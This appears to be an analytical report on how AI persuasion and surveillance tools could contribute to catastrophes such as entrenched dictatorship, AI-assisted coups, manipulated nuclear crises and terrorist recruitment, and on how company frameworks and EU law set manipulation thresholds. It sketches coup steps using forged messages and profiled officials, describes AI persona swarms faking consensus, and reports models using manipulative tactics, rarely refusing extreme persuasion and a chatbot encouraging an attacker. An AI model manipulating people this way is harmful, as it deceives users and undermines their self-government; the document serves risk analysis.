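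A few owners could control mass media long before AI, as German radio shows. But newspaper owners and ministers of propaganda depended on editors, teachers and censors, who could refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. The owner of a chatbot can bypass most of these people, as the changes to Grok's instructions showed. In one of Barnes's scenarios, authoritarian states replace teachers with AI tutors and indoctrinate children slightly more effectively, partly because no dissenting teachers remain. Engineers could still refuse orders or leak them, but the owner or state would have far fewer people to persuade or frighten into silence.

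### When does a lower cost matter?

Machine-written argument is new, but a difference in kind can be unimportant. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot tell some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and the estimated difference in persuasion was 0.00 on a five-point scale.

A difference in degree can matter a great deal if it makes a campaign affordable. Censorship is a good example, because it does not depend on getting an audience's attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government wants to check every post by 10 million people who each post 20 times a day. If one censor can check 2,000 posts a day, the government needs 100,000 censors. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost $1 billion a year.

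Now suppose a language model reads every post for a hundredth of a cent and passes 1% of them to human censors. The government then needs only 1,000 censors instead of 100,000, so 99,000 fewer employees know what it is deleting. The censors cost $10 million a year and the model about $7 million. A government that could never have afforded $1 billion a year might easily afford the combined $17 million.

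The model would make mistakes, but a government willing to delete harmless posts could accept them. A reader who replied to *Risks from AI persuasion* imagined a similar hundredfold fall in the cost of censorship, combined with propaganda twice as effective. They thought this would be very dangerous even without charismatic chatbots, because ideologies with access to the tools would spread and become entrenched at the expense of ideologies without them.

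A campaign that relies on conversation faces a different limit, because it has to find people who will chat with a bot. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding them. To estimate the cost of each persuaded voter, they assumed that one conversation in 20 would produce a lasting change of mind.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
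| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Nearly all the cost of each conversation comes from getting someone to start talking, and the model accounts for only 5 cents. If the model became free, the cost of a conversation in the first row would fall from $3.68 to $3.63, and the cost of a persuaded voter from $74 to $73.

There is also a limit to how many conversations a campaign can buy. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 sent the bot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. The survey panel was cheaper but had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

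Even the chatbot's cost advantage over ordinary advertising depends on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed that a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in a real campaign, while the chatbot would keep all of its own. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At the median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Field experiments on campaigns give some support to the 1% figure, so the true cost of advertising is very uncertain.

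A company whose assistant people already use every day would pay little to get their attention, so its main cost would be the 5 cents per conversation. At the assumed success rate of one in 20, that would be $1 per persuaded voter. Kalla's results suggest that covert persuasion would succeed much less often, but even if it worked in only one conversation in 1,000, the cost would be $50 per persuaded voter, about the same as the cheapest method in the table.

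## By what routes could misuse lead to catastrophe?

To cause a catastrophe, someone has to use influence over people to bring about death or loss of freedom on a large scale, which a small shift in public opinion does not do by itself. The attempt can fail at several points. Five outcomes seem plausible enough to examine: a government that nobody can remove, a seizure of power, a war between major powers, mass killing by incited or recruited people, and a society too divided to cope with some other disaster. They differ greatly in how many people would have to change their minds.

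### Rule that nobody can remove

The likely actor is a ruling party or leader that already controls the police and courts. It needs records on most of the population, a way to pick out likely organisers, and penalties that people cannot ignore. The steps might be:

1. The government ties daily life to services that record what people do, such as payments, travel and phones.
2. Its analysts use the records to find people who might organise others.
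3. Police detain these people, or the government quietly cuts them off, for example by hiding their posts from anyone who might agree.
4. The government watches its own police and army officers in the same way, so that they keep obeying.
5. When the leader dies, a successor takes over the whole system.

Stopping a few people can be enough to keep a riot from spreading, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical. A government could therefore keep a riot from spreading by removing the right person, without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

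Real crowds have several people ready to act at each point, and a government cannot tell from phone records how many companions someone needs before acting. It would therefore have to remove many more people than the example suggests. The authorities in Xinjiang, the nearest precedent, were willing to do that.

East Germany is a better test of whether such rule lasts. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more than 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It broke up dissident groups by spreading rumours, ruining careers and turning friends against each other, often without the victims knowing why. Yet on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, the security forces did not open fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime lacked Soviet support and officials willing to order a massacre.

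Loyalty inside the regime is therefore the most likely weak point. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A system that controls only the public would protect a dictator from uprisings but not from insiders. He could also use the system to watch his generals, but whoever ran it would then be well placed to overthrow him.

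The main objection to the prospect of a permanent world dictatorship is that totalitarian states have been rare, none has come close to ruling the world, and some dissent would probably survive even under a very powerful one. Martin raises it in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering. The objection is a good one, but one large country's permanent loss of freedom would also be catastrophic, and Martin considers a milder growth of authoritarianism more plausible than a global dictatorship.

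Catastrophic misuse could also begin in a democracy. In one of Martin's scenarios, an alliance of democracies adopts mass surveillance as a temporary measure after a series of terrorist attacks and never ends it. The persuasion tools the alliance built to counter foreign propaganda start to distort its own officials' decisions.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Coups usually need many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and the technicians who keep broadcasts running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing these people's work. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader regardless of the law, systems that people rely on without knowing about their hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. The plotter could be a head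 of government, a general or the head of an AI company.

A behaviour-steering system would help coup plotters deal with the people whom AI could not replace. The plotters would list the commanders, judges and officials able to block them, and use messages and personnel records to predict who would resist. Over several months, they would move the likely resisters to other jobs. On the day of the coup, they would delay some messages and forge others so that each remaining official believed everyone else had accepted the new leader. They would then have to keep power until the officials actually did accept the new leader.

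The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers want to avoid fighting one another during a coup, so they tend to back the side they expect to win. Plotters could therefore gain the obedience of even an officer who opposes the coup by changing what he expects his colleagues to do, which is easier than changing his convictions.

The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey shows how the plan could fail. The plotters captured the state broadcaster and had a presenter read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private TV channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets, and the coup soon collapsed. Plotters who controlled the phone networks and the AI assistants that officials used might have stopped the call, but they would also have needed to block every other way he could reach the public. Long preparation also gives many people a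 chance to notice and leak the plan.

The Turkish government's response to the coup is a precedent for profiling officials. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and prosecutors treated use of a messaging app called ByLock as evidence of belonging to the movement they blamed for the coup. In December 2017, prosecutors acknowledged that 11,480 people had been wrongly linked to the app. A leader who mainly wants a compliant civil service can tolerate such errors.

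Nobody has shown AI persuading an officer to break the law, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt that it could help plotters stage a coup. But plotters don't need to win over every officer, because many can simply stay in their barracks. And as armies and ministries hand more work to AI, fewer people will be in a position to refuse. How far this answers the sceptics depends on how much work is handed over, since a coup against a large modern state would still need thousands of people to cooperate.

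### Misleading leaders in a military crisis

In July 1870, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck received a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador. He shortened it so that the exchange sounded insulting and gave it to the press. He hoped France would declare war, and for that he needed only a good prediction of how its already angry government would react. France declared war within a week.

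A modern operator might be a country that would gain from a war between two rivals, a faction that wants its own government to fight, or a terrorist group. It would need detailed information about a few leaders and their advisers, convincing forgeries, and a way to reach those people. GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians suggest that someone is interested in collecting this kind of information.

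The operator would probably wait for a crisis, when leaders have less time to check evidence. It would use a leader's speeches and past decisions to predict what would alarm them most, such as an order to move nuclear weapons. It would then forge evidence of it and plant that evidence in several places so that each source seemed to confirm the others. The AI tools that summarise intelligence for the leader's staff would be a useful target, because one corrupted summary could mislead many advisers. The operator would also have to keep the truth from the leader until the order to attack went out.

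The forgery would probably fail when someone compared it with evidence the operator could not fake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Ground radar did not confirm the launch. To cause a war, the operator would have to get past people like Petrov as well as several independent systems.

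The strongest reason for doubt is that nuclear powers also have direct lines to one another and expect their enemies to deceive them. These precautions help only if leaders use and trust them. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented news story, in which an Israeli politician threatened to destroy Pakistan, by publicly reminding Israel that his country had nuclear weapons too. The incident did not escalate, but no crisis was under way at the time. During a crisis, an operator might do more damage by convincing a leader that a truthful reassurance was a trick than by inventing an attack, and this could require less forgery.

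Of the misuse risks he examined, Martin considers war the biggest threat, rating it high in severity and moderate in plausibility. His reasons mostly concern new weapons, arms races and automated command, so the rating does not apply directly to the risk of leaders being manipulated. In the scenario closest to that risk, a fault in a Russian AI monitoring system causes a false alarm, and NATO responds by striking first. The false alarm is accidental, but a deliberate false signal could have the same result.

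### Incitement and recruitment to mass violence

A regime that wanted a massacre would use AI to influence many people, whereas a terrorist group might use it to find a few skilled recruits. The regime would have to convince people that a minority was about to attack them, assure them that nobody would punish them for killing, direct them to the victims and keep other countries from intervening. A language model could write rumours in every local dialect that named real villages and families, and a social media feed could show those rumours to the people most likely to act on them.

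Myanmar is the closest precedent involving a ranking algorithm. Military personnel ran Facebook pages that posed as fan pages for pop stars and national heroes, then used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2017, the army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. It is unclear how many attacks the posts caused, since soldiers under orders did much of the killing.

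Propaganda cannot provide weapons, organisation or protection from punishment, so a propaganda campaign without them would probably end in scattered attacks. A regime that already has them may not need AI. However, radio is estimated to have accounted for a tenth of participants in the Rwandan genocide, which suggests that propaganda can draw many more people into killing that is already under way.

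Recruitment requires persuading far fewer people. In the scenario Martin calls "21st Century Visigoths", terrorists use persuasion tools to radicalise technical experts, who help them build weapons with AI. In the worst version, an engineered virus kills more than half of humanity. Martin rates the scenario 5 for plausibility and 8 for severity, on scales from 1 to 10.

Persuasion experiments measure average effects, which are a poor guide to the risk that a group uses AI to recruit a few people. Suppose a system talks to 100,000 people with scientific training and wins over one in 20,000. The average opinion would barely move, but the group would have five recruits. Approaching so many people might also make the recruitment fail. If one person in 1,000 reported the approach, the police would receive 100 reports, and officers could pose as willing recruits.

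The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists without AI. In March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people, but its attempts to use biological weapons all failed, despite its money and expertise. This supports the objection that making a weapon is harder than finding someone willing to use it. AI could change that by making weapons easier to build. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards failed, finding willing people might become the harder task.

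A chatbot has already encouraged a would-be killer, though nobody had instructed it to. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which responded warmly to his plan. The case is weak evidence about recruitment, because the chatbot was not being used to recruit anyone and Chail was seriously mentally ill.

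### A society that cannot act together

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in 2020 that persuasion could do its worst damage by weakening a society's ability to handle other problems. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, he imagines political and religious movements using AI to persuade outsiders and keep their own members loyal. In this scenario, large movements have more money and data, so they get better tools and grow further, leaving fewer, stronger ideologies with less internal disagreement. People learn that listening to an opponent's argument is risky, so they consider only whose side the speaker is on. They then cannot agree on how to respond to a pandemic or a dangerous new technology.

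No single actor has to plan all this. A movement needs only a modest advantage, such as a tool that makes its messages spread 10% better, to use Kokotajlo's example. If that advantage applied at each of 20 rounds of sharing, the messages would reach nearly seven times as many people (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), provided there were still new people to reach. Some AI safety researchers add that parents might shield their children from all outside material for fear that a hostile AI would manipulate them. After a generation, rival groups might agree on few facts.

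Kokotajlo was unsure about much of this. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so that shared judgement would get worse but not collapse. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also considered whether truth might win if every side had excellent arguments, but thought the internet's record made this unlikely. Costello and colleagues later found that a model without safeguards was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at rebutting them, which gives some support to his doubt.

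Groups of fake people run by AI could speed up the process. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a "swarm" of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories for long periods. They pursue a shared goal but vary what they say, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were often easy to detect because they posted the same text at the same time. Each persona in a swarm could have its own writing style, photograph and daily routine, and could spend months in a community before mentioning politics.

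Swarms could fake agreement as well as write arguments. Suppose you think a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that people endorse true claims 60% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Five endorsements raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so you should be about 88% confident. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have endorsed the claim either way, you should still be only 50% confident. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses swarms in Africa, also describes manufactured consensus as a danger. It explains how operators could combine names, accents, religious symbols and political memories to make a persona look like a member of a particular community.

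Schroeder and colleagues describe other uses of swarms. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or election official out of public life. They could spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until people accepted an "emergency" postponement of an election, which would help someone trying to seize or keep power. Operators might even welcome exposure, because people who know that swarms exist may start to suspect real users of being bots.

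These are possibilities, and Schroeder and colleagues stress that platforms and governments could make them less likely. They also note that on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They do not call the campaign a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, and they think AI could make such operations cheaper and faster than they were when humans ran them. But more convincing accounts would not help much if they reached the same small audience.

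The nearest precedents for this route come from epidemics. In the early 2000s, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the use of effective drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. In 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines. The US campaign is closer to deliberate misuse, but the South African delay did far more measurable harm, and it resulted from the beliefs of a president and his advisers.

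This route would end in catastrophe only if persuasion improved faster than people's defences against it and, at the same time, a disaster struck that only broad cooperation could contain. Critics can reasonably reply that societies have survived centuries of propaganda and bitter disagreement. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to turn to smaller communities and to news outlets they can hold accountable. Platforms also have a financial reason to act if users start to leave.

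However, a small loss of cooperation can matter in an epidemic. Imagine a disease that each patient would pass to five others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine that gives full protection. If 82% of people take the vaccine, each patient infects an average of 0.9 others (5 × 0.18) and the outbreak shrinks. If a campaign lowers that figure to 78%, each patient infects 1.1 others and the outbreak grows. The same 4-point drop would make little difference if it started from 95%, because the outbreak would still shrink.

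### Multiplying the steps

Each route requires several things to happen, so its overall probability depends on how they are connected:

P(all steps) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × …

Here is an illustration for a seizure of power in one country. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Average | If the tools are strong | If the tools are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone able to try does so within ten years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
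| The preparations stay secret | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Enough officials and officers comply or stay out | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Nobody reverses the coup in its first weeks | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| The new rulers become almost impossible to remove | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| All five steps | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.002% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is correct only if success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose the plotters' tools are equally likely to be strong or weak. The average chance at each step is the same as before, but the overall probability is now the average of 1.6% with strong tools and 0.002% with weak ones. That is about 0.8%, nearly four times the first answer.

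The estimated risk rises because each success is evidence that the tools are strong. If the preparations stay secret, the chance that the tools are strong rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that enough people comply rises from 40% to 58%. An analyst who kept using 40% would underestimate the risk.

Secrecy can also make compliance less likely, because plotters who keep their secret by telling very few people have few allies on the day. If the chance of enough people complying is 10% when the plan has stayed secret and 70% when it has not, the average is still 40%. But the plot now succeeds in only 0.05% of cases, provided the other steps keep their average chances.

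The same average figures can therefore produce estimates of 0.05%, 0.2% or 0.8%. Even the lower estimates would not make the worldwide danger negligible. If 50 countries each had an independent 0.2% chance, the chance of at least one success in the decade would be about 10%.

### How much mass persuasion the routes need

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in the opinions of ordinary people. Only some of the routes depend on such changes.

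| Route | Whom the operator has to influence | Mass persuasion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Likely organisers, and the regime's own officers | Little, if penalties work |
| Seizure of power | Officials, commanders and judges | Little at first, more if the public resists |
| War from a manipulated crisis | A few leaders and advisers | Almost none |
| Massacre | Militia members and their neighbours | Some, among people who are already hostile |
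| Terrorist recruitment | A handful of skilled people | None, though the search may be wide |
| Damage to shared judgement | Much of the population | A great deal, unless a few leaders block the response |

AI persuasion has had weak effects outside the laboratory, which is a good reason to doubt that it will soon wreck a whole society's judgement. These weak effects are much weaker evidence about the risk of coups, military crises or terrorist recruitment. Lasting authoritarian rule depends more on the quality of surveillance and the loyalty of the police than on whether chatbots can change votes.

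In Martin's scenario "Silent Strings", a dictatorship spreads mainly by persuasion, as a coalition uses AI propaganda and economic pressure to promote a totalitarian ideology around the world. He rates its severity 5 out of 10 and its plausibility 3, partly because there is little evidence that AI can convert whole populations without force. "Hell on Earth", in which AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering, gets 2 for plausibility and 8 for severity. A more ordinary breakdown, in which unreliable AI and misinformation leave people unable to find accurate information, gets 7 for plausibility but only 2 for severity. Terrorist recruitment stands out because it scores fairly high on both.

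These scores are Martin's first impressions, and he assumes a world ten to twenty years from now with much more advanced AI. On his severity scale, 10 means that humanity would certainly lose its long-term potential for good. He drew on an earlier survey that asked researchers to estimate the probabilities of different AI catastrophes. In the median answers, war, misuse and "other" scenarios together made up about 40% of the total. The researchers had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a 7-point scale.

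Other assessments describe the dangers without scoring them this way. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list persuasive AI and the concentration of power among malicious uses, alongside biological terrorism. They warn that a government could use AI to control which information people trust, and that a regime with enough control could entrench its values for a very long time. Bengio and colleagues also class influence and manipulation as a malicious use, but they put threats to human autonomy in a separate group of systemic risks, which can arise without anyone intending harm.

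### Losing control without a misuser

People could also lose power over their own future without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, that need would weaken. Some oil-rich states are a limited comparison, since a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and is often less responsive to what they want.

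Each step could make sense for whoever took it. A company would replace workers because AI was cheaper, and a ministry would use AI advice because it was better. A media company would let software choose whatever held people's attention. In a scenario called "Heaven on Earth", Martin imagines this last step leading to AI entertainment and companions so appealing that many people neglect their families and communities. The owners want only to keep their users, but the feedback loop changes what people value.

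Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why voters might not stop this, although in principle they could at any point. A company or country that held back could lose to rivals that did not, and people's political influence would shrink along with their economic importance. Vetting users or refusing harmful requests would not help, because nobody involved would be asking for anything harmful.

Gradual disempowerment would also make deliberate misuse easier. In 1989, the East German leadership depended on thousands of police officers and soldiers who might have refused to shoot. A government that used machines for that work would need to persuade far fewer people.

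## What would count as a genuine escalation?

A change counts as an escalation if it materially increases the risk of catastrophic harm. A cheaper or newer form of an old practice doesn't count unless it also increases that risk. Several AI companies and the European Union have tried to define in advance when AI manipulation would call for stronger safeguards. The company standards mostly concern what a model can do, but the risk of catastrophe depends just as much on who controls a system and whom it reaches.

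### Google DeepMind's threshold, clause by clause

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose a severe risk if the company does not act. Google added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of April 2026. A model reaches this level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

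"Systematically" presumably means the effect recurs across people and occasions, and "substantially" that it is large, but the framework gives no number for either. Many readers would call the AI Security Institute's result systematic and substantial, since nearly half the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. But Google's wording also requires a change in behaviour, and the only behaviour those experiments measured was giving to charity.

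The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts. For an earlier model, Google focused on areas where its own experts thought severe harm "least remote", and its large study covered public policy, investments and food supplements. None of these closely resembles an officer's decision to join a coup. Researchers could hardly test such a decision directly, so any threshold has to rely on inference from milder cases.

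Because the level refers to interactions with the model, it is mostly limited to systems that people talk to. A chatbot that befriended voters for a year could reach it, but a feed that reorders other people's posts or a police database would not naturally fit. Google also owns YouTube, but the framework covers general-purpose frontier models, not ordinary recommendation algorithms.

The harm must be both severe and additional. For a single kind of disaster, the calculation is

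additional expected harm = (probability with the model − probability without it) × size of the harm

Suppose a model raises the chance of a massacre of 500,000 people from 1% to 1.2%. The additional expected harm is 0.002 × 500,000, or 1,000 deaths. The framework gives no figure for severe harm, so it is unclear whether that would be enough. Nobody can measure the two probabilities either, so the decision depends on experts' judgement about who might misuse the model and how. The same model could fall short of the level one year and reach it in a later year because the world had become more dangerous.

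Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human oversight, but not for manipulation. It therefore has no separate manipulation level for a model that might do grave damage that voters could later repair, such as one that could help someone steal an election. Google does set alert thresholds, but these warn that a model is approaching a critical level.

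### Security and insiders

Once a model reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect it from theft. This is the second level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends the same level for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

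Google DeepMind says it has not gone further on manipulation because the harm would unfold more slowly than in other areas and society has ways to defend itself, so stricter security might not justify slowing innovation. The experiments offer some support for this. Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within months, and warnings and corrections have worked in some studies. But people can use those defences only if they know that someone is trying to influence them. A forged order during a coup or a military crisis could also do damage within hours.

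Google's approach to insiders has a larger gap. Its framework defines misuse as the use of released or stolen models by "threat actors". Google says that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address insider misuse, so nothing more is needed for now. That is a reasonable response to the risk of a rogue employee. According to xAI, one employee was responsible for the February 2025 change to Grok's instructions, and tighter access controls might have prevented it.

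These controls do not restrain the people who set them. If a company's owner ordered engineers to slant an assistant's answers, the engineers could pass every background check and have full permission to make the change. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, though it requires safeguards against the risks of automated AI research for dangerous internal uses too. Executives who used an unreleased model to plan a political campaign would therefore not trigger the misuse safeguards.

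Outsiders would have little power to intervene. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the framework's stronger security but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The review points out that the framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when the company's teams disagree.

### What the tests have found

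Google had developed tests with human participants by the time it introduced the level, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results of one test with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments on the topic.

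Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour, and Google found no significant difference between the two models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near an alert threshold. The report does not give that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect would have reached it.

The comparison between the models was also imprecise. If half of the 421 people talked to each model, chance would typically shift the difference in, for example, petition-signing rates by up to about 5 percentage points. A real improvement of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

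Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, though Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. It was also more willing to argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that it almost never refused such requests. On the same topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion in 35% of cases, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in under 10%. Capability levels describe what a model could do without safeguards, so they don't account for this willingness. But a willing model may be more useful to someone with no technical skill than a slightly more persuasive one that refuses.

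Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that in the company's larger study, Gemini 3 Pro was least effective on health. The researchers thought its built-in caution about health might partly explain this. Someone who removed that caution might get a stronger effect, so a test of the threshold needs to remove it too.

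Google announced its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation. In the company's summary, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google names three thresholds that it cannot rule out the model approaching, concerning cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation is not among them, which suggests that Google considers the model further from that threshold.

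Chinese researchers reached a more cautious conclusion, rating models as green, yellow or red. A yellow rating means stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red rating means suspending development or release. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, describes their persuasion test, which had about 9,000 participants and found a positive correlation between a model's capability and its persuasiveness. The researchers rated most models yellow for persuasion and none red.

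A 2026 update tested how well newer models could persuade other language models. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model changing its answer is weak evidence of how people would respond, as the exaggerated effects in Park and colleagues' simulations suggest. Neither kind of test shows whether an operator could find an audience.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical, with critical meaning that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI rated its o1 model medium in 2024. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that first version, names persuasion and autonomy as the categories its author worried about most.

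In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Under the revised framework, it would track a risk only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products in political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations.

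There is a good case for this decision. An ordinary persuasion campaign takes time, its effects usually fade, and opponents can answer it. A company may also carry out its strictest procedures better if it concentrates them on pandemics and cyberattacks. But a leader who used persuasion to seize power might be impossible to remove, so some of the harm could be irremediable. OpenAI's alternatives also mainly target customers who misuse its products, and would do little if the company itself decided to influence its users.

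Other developers have kept harmful manipulation as a category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it alongside weapons and cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities xAI assesses. xAI groups the model's other risks under malicious use and loss of control. Neither heading obviously covers an owner changing a chatbot's politics, as happened with Grok.

### What European law covers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition could therefore cover a plot to mislead a few generals as well as a campaign aimed at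 millions of voters.

OpenAI signed the Code, so in Europe it agreed to assess a risk it had dropped from its main framework. The GovAI reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate frameworks to meet their legal obligations. The Code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with similar models could reach different answers.

Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI whatever the capability of the model. The main ban on manipulation has several parts:

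- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

This ban applies to a system's owner as well as its customers. It covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove what an owner intended. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, among other factors.

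The ban would still be hard to apply to a political campaign. A chatbot that persuades with carefully selected but accurate facts may not be using a manipulative technique. The best evidence that it had changed any votes would come from randomised tests that only the company can run. The harm from a distorted election is also spread across a country and may be hard to trace to any one person's decision.

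The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. A European intelligence agency could build a system to influence a foreign population, or its own, without breaching Article 5. Other laws, such as national constitutions or human rights treaties, might stop it. The Act would apply if an ordinary police force used the same system to investigate crime.

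### How the baseline decides the answer

Every claim that AI adds to a danger depends on what would have happened otherwise. The risk a system adds is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm in the baseline

The baseline is the situation chosen for comparison, and different baselines can lead to opposite answers from the same data. The AI Security Institute's AI moved opinion far more than an unrelated chat did, but no more than coached debaters did once the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. The AI might therefore add little to what a skilled person can do per conversation, but it might add a great deal for a given budget, because champion debaters are scarce and expensive.

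Google DeepMind uses two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a critical level, it compares the harm with what would happen in a world without generative AI. Its tests use the cards as a substitute for that world, although someone trying to persuade people without AI might hire canvassers, make a good video or buy advertisements. The comparison will also become more hypothetical over time, because no society without generative AI will be left to compare with.

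A world without generative AI would still contain Facebook's ranking algorithm and most of the technology used in Xinjiang, so the harm those systems already do is part of the baseline. Only harm added by generative models can count towards the level. This baseline is sensible for a company deciding how to protect a new language model, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know how dangerous behaviour-steering systems are in general.

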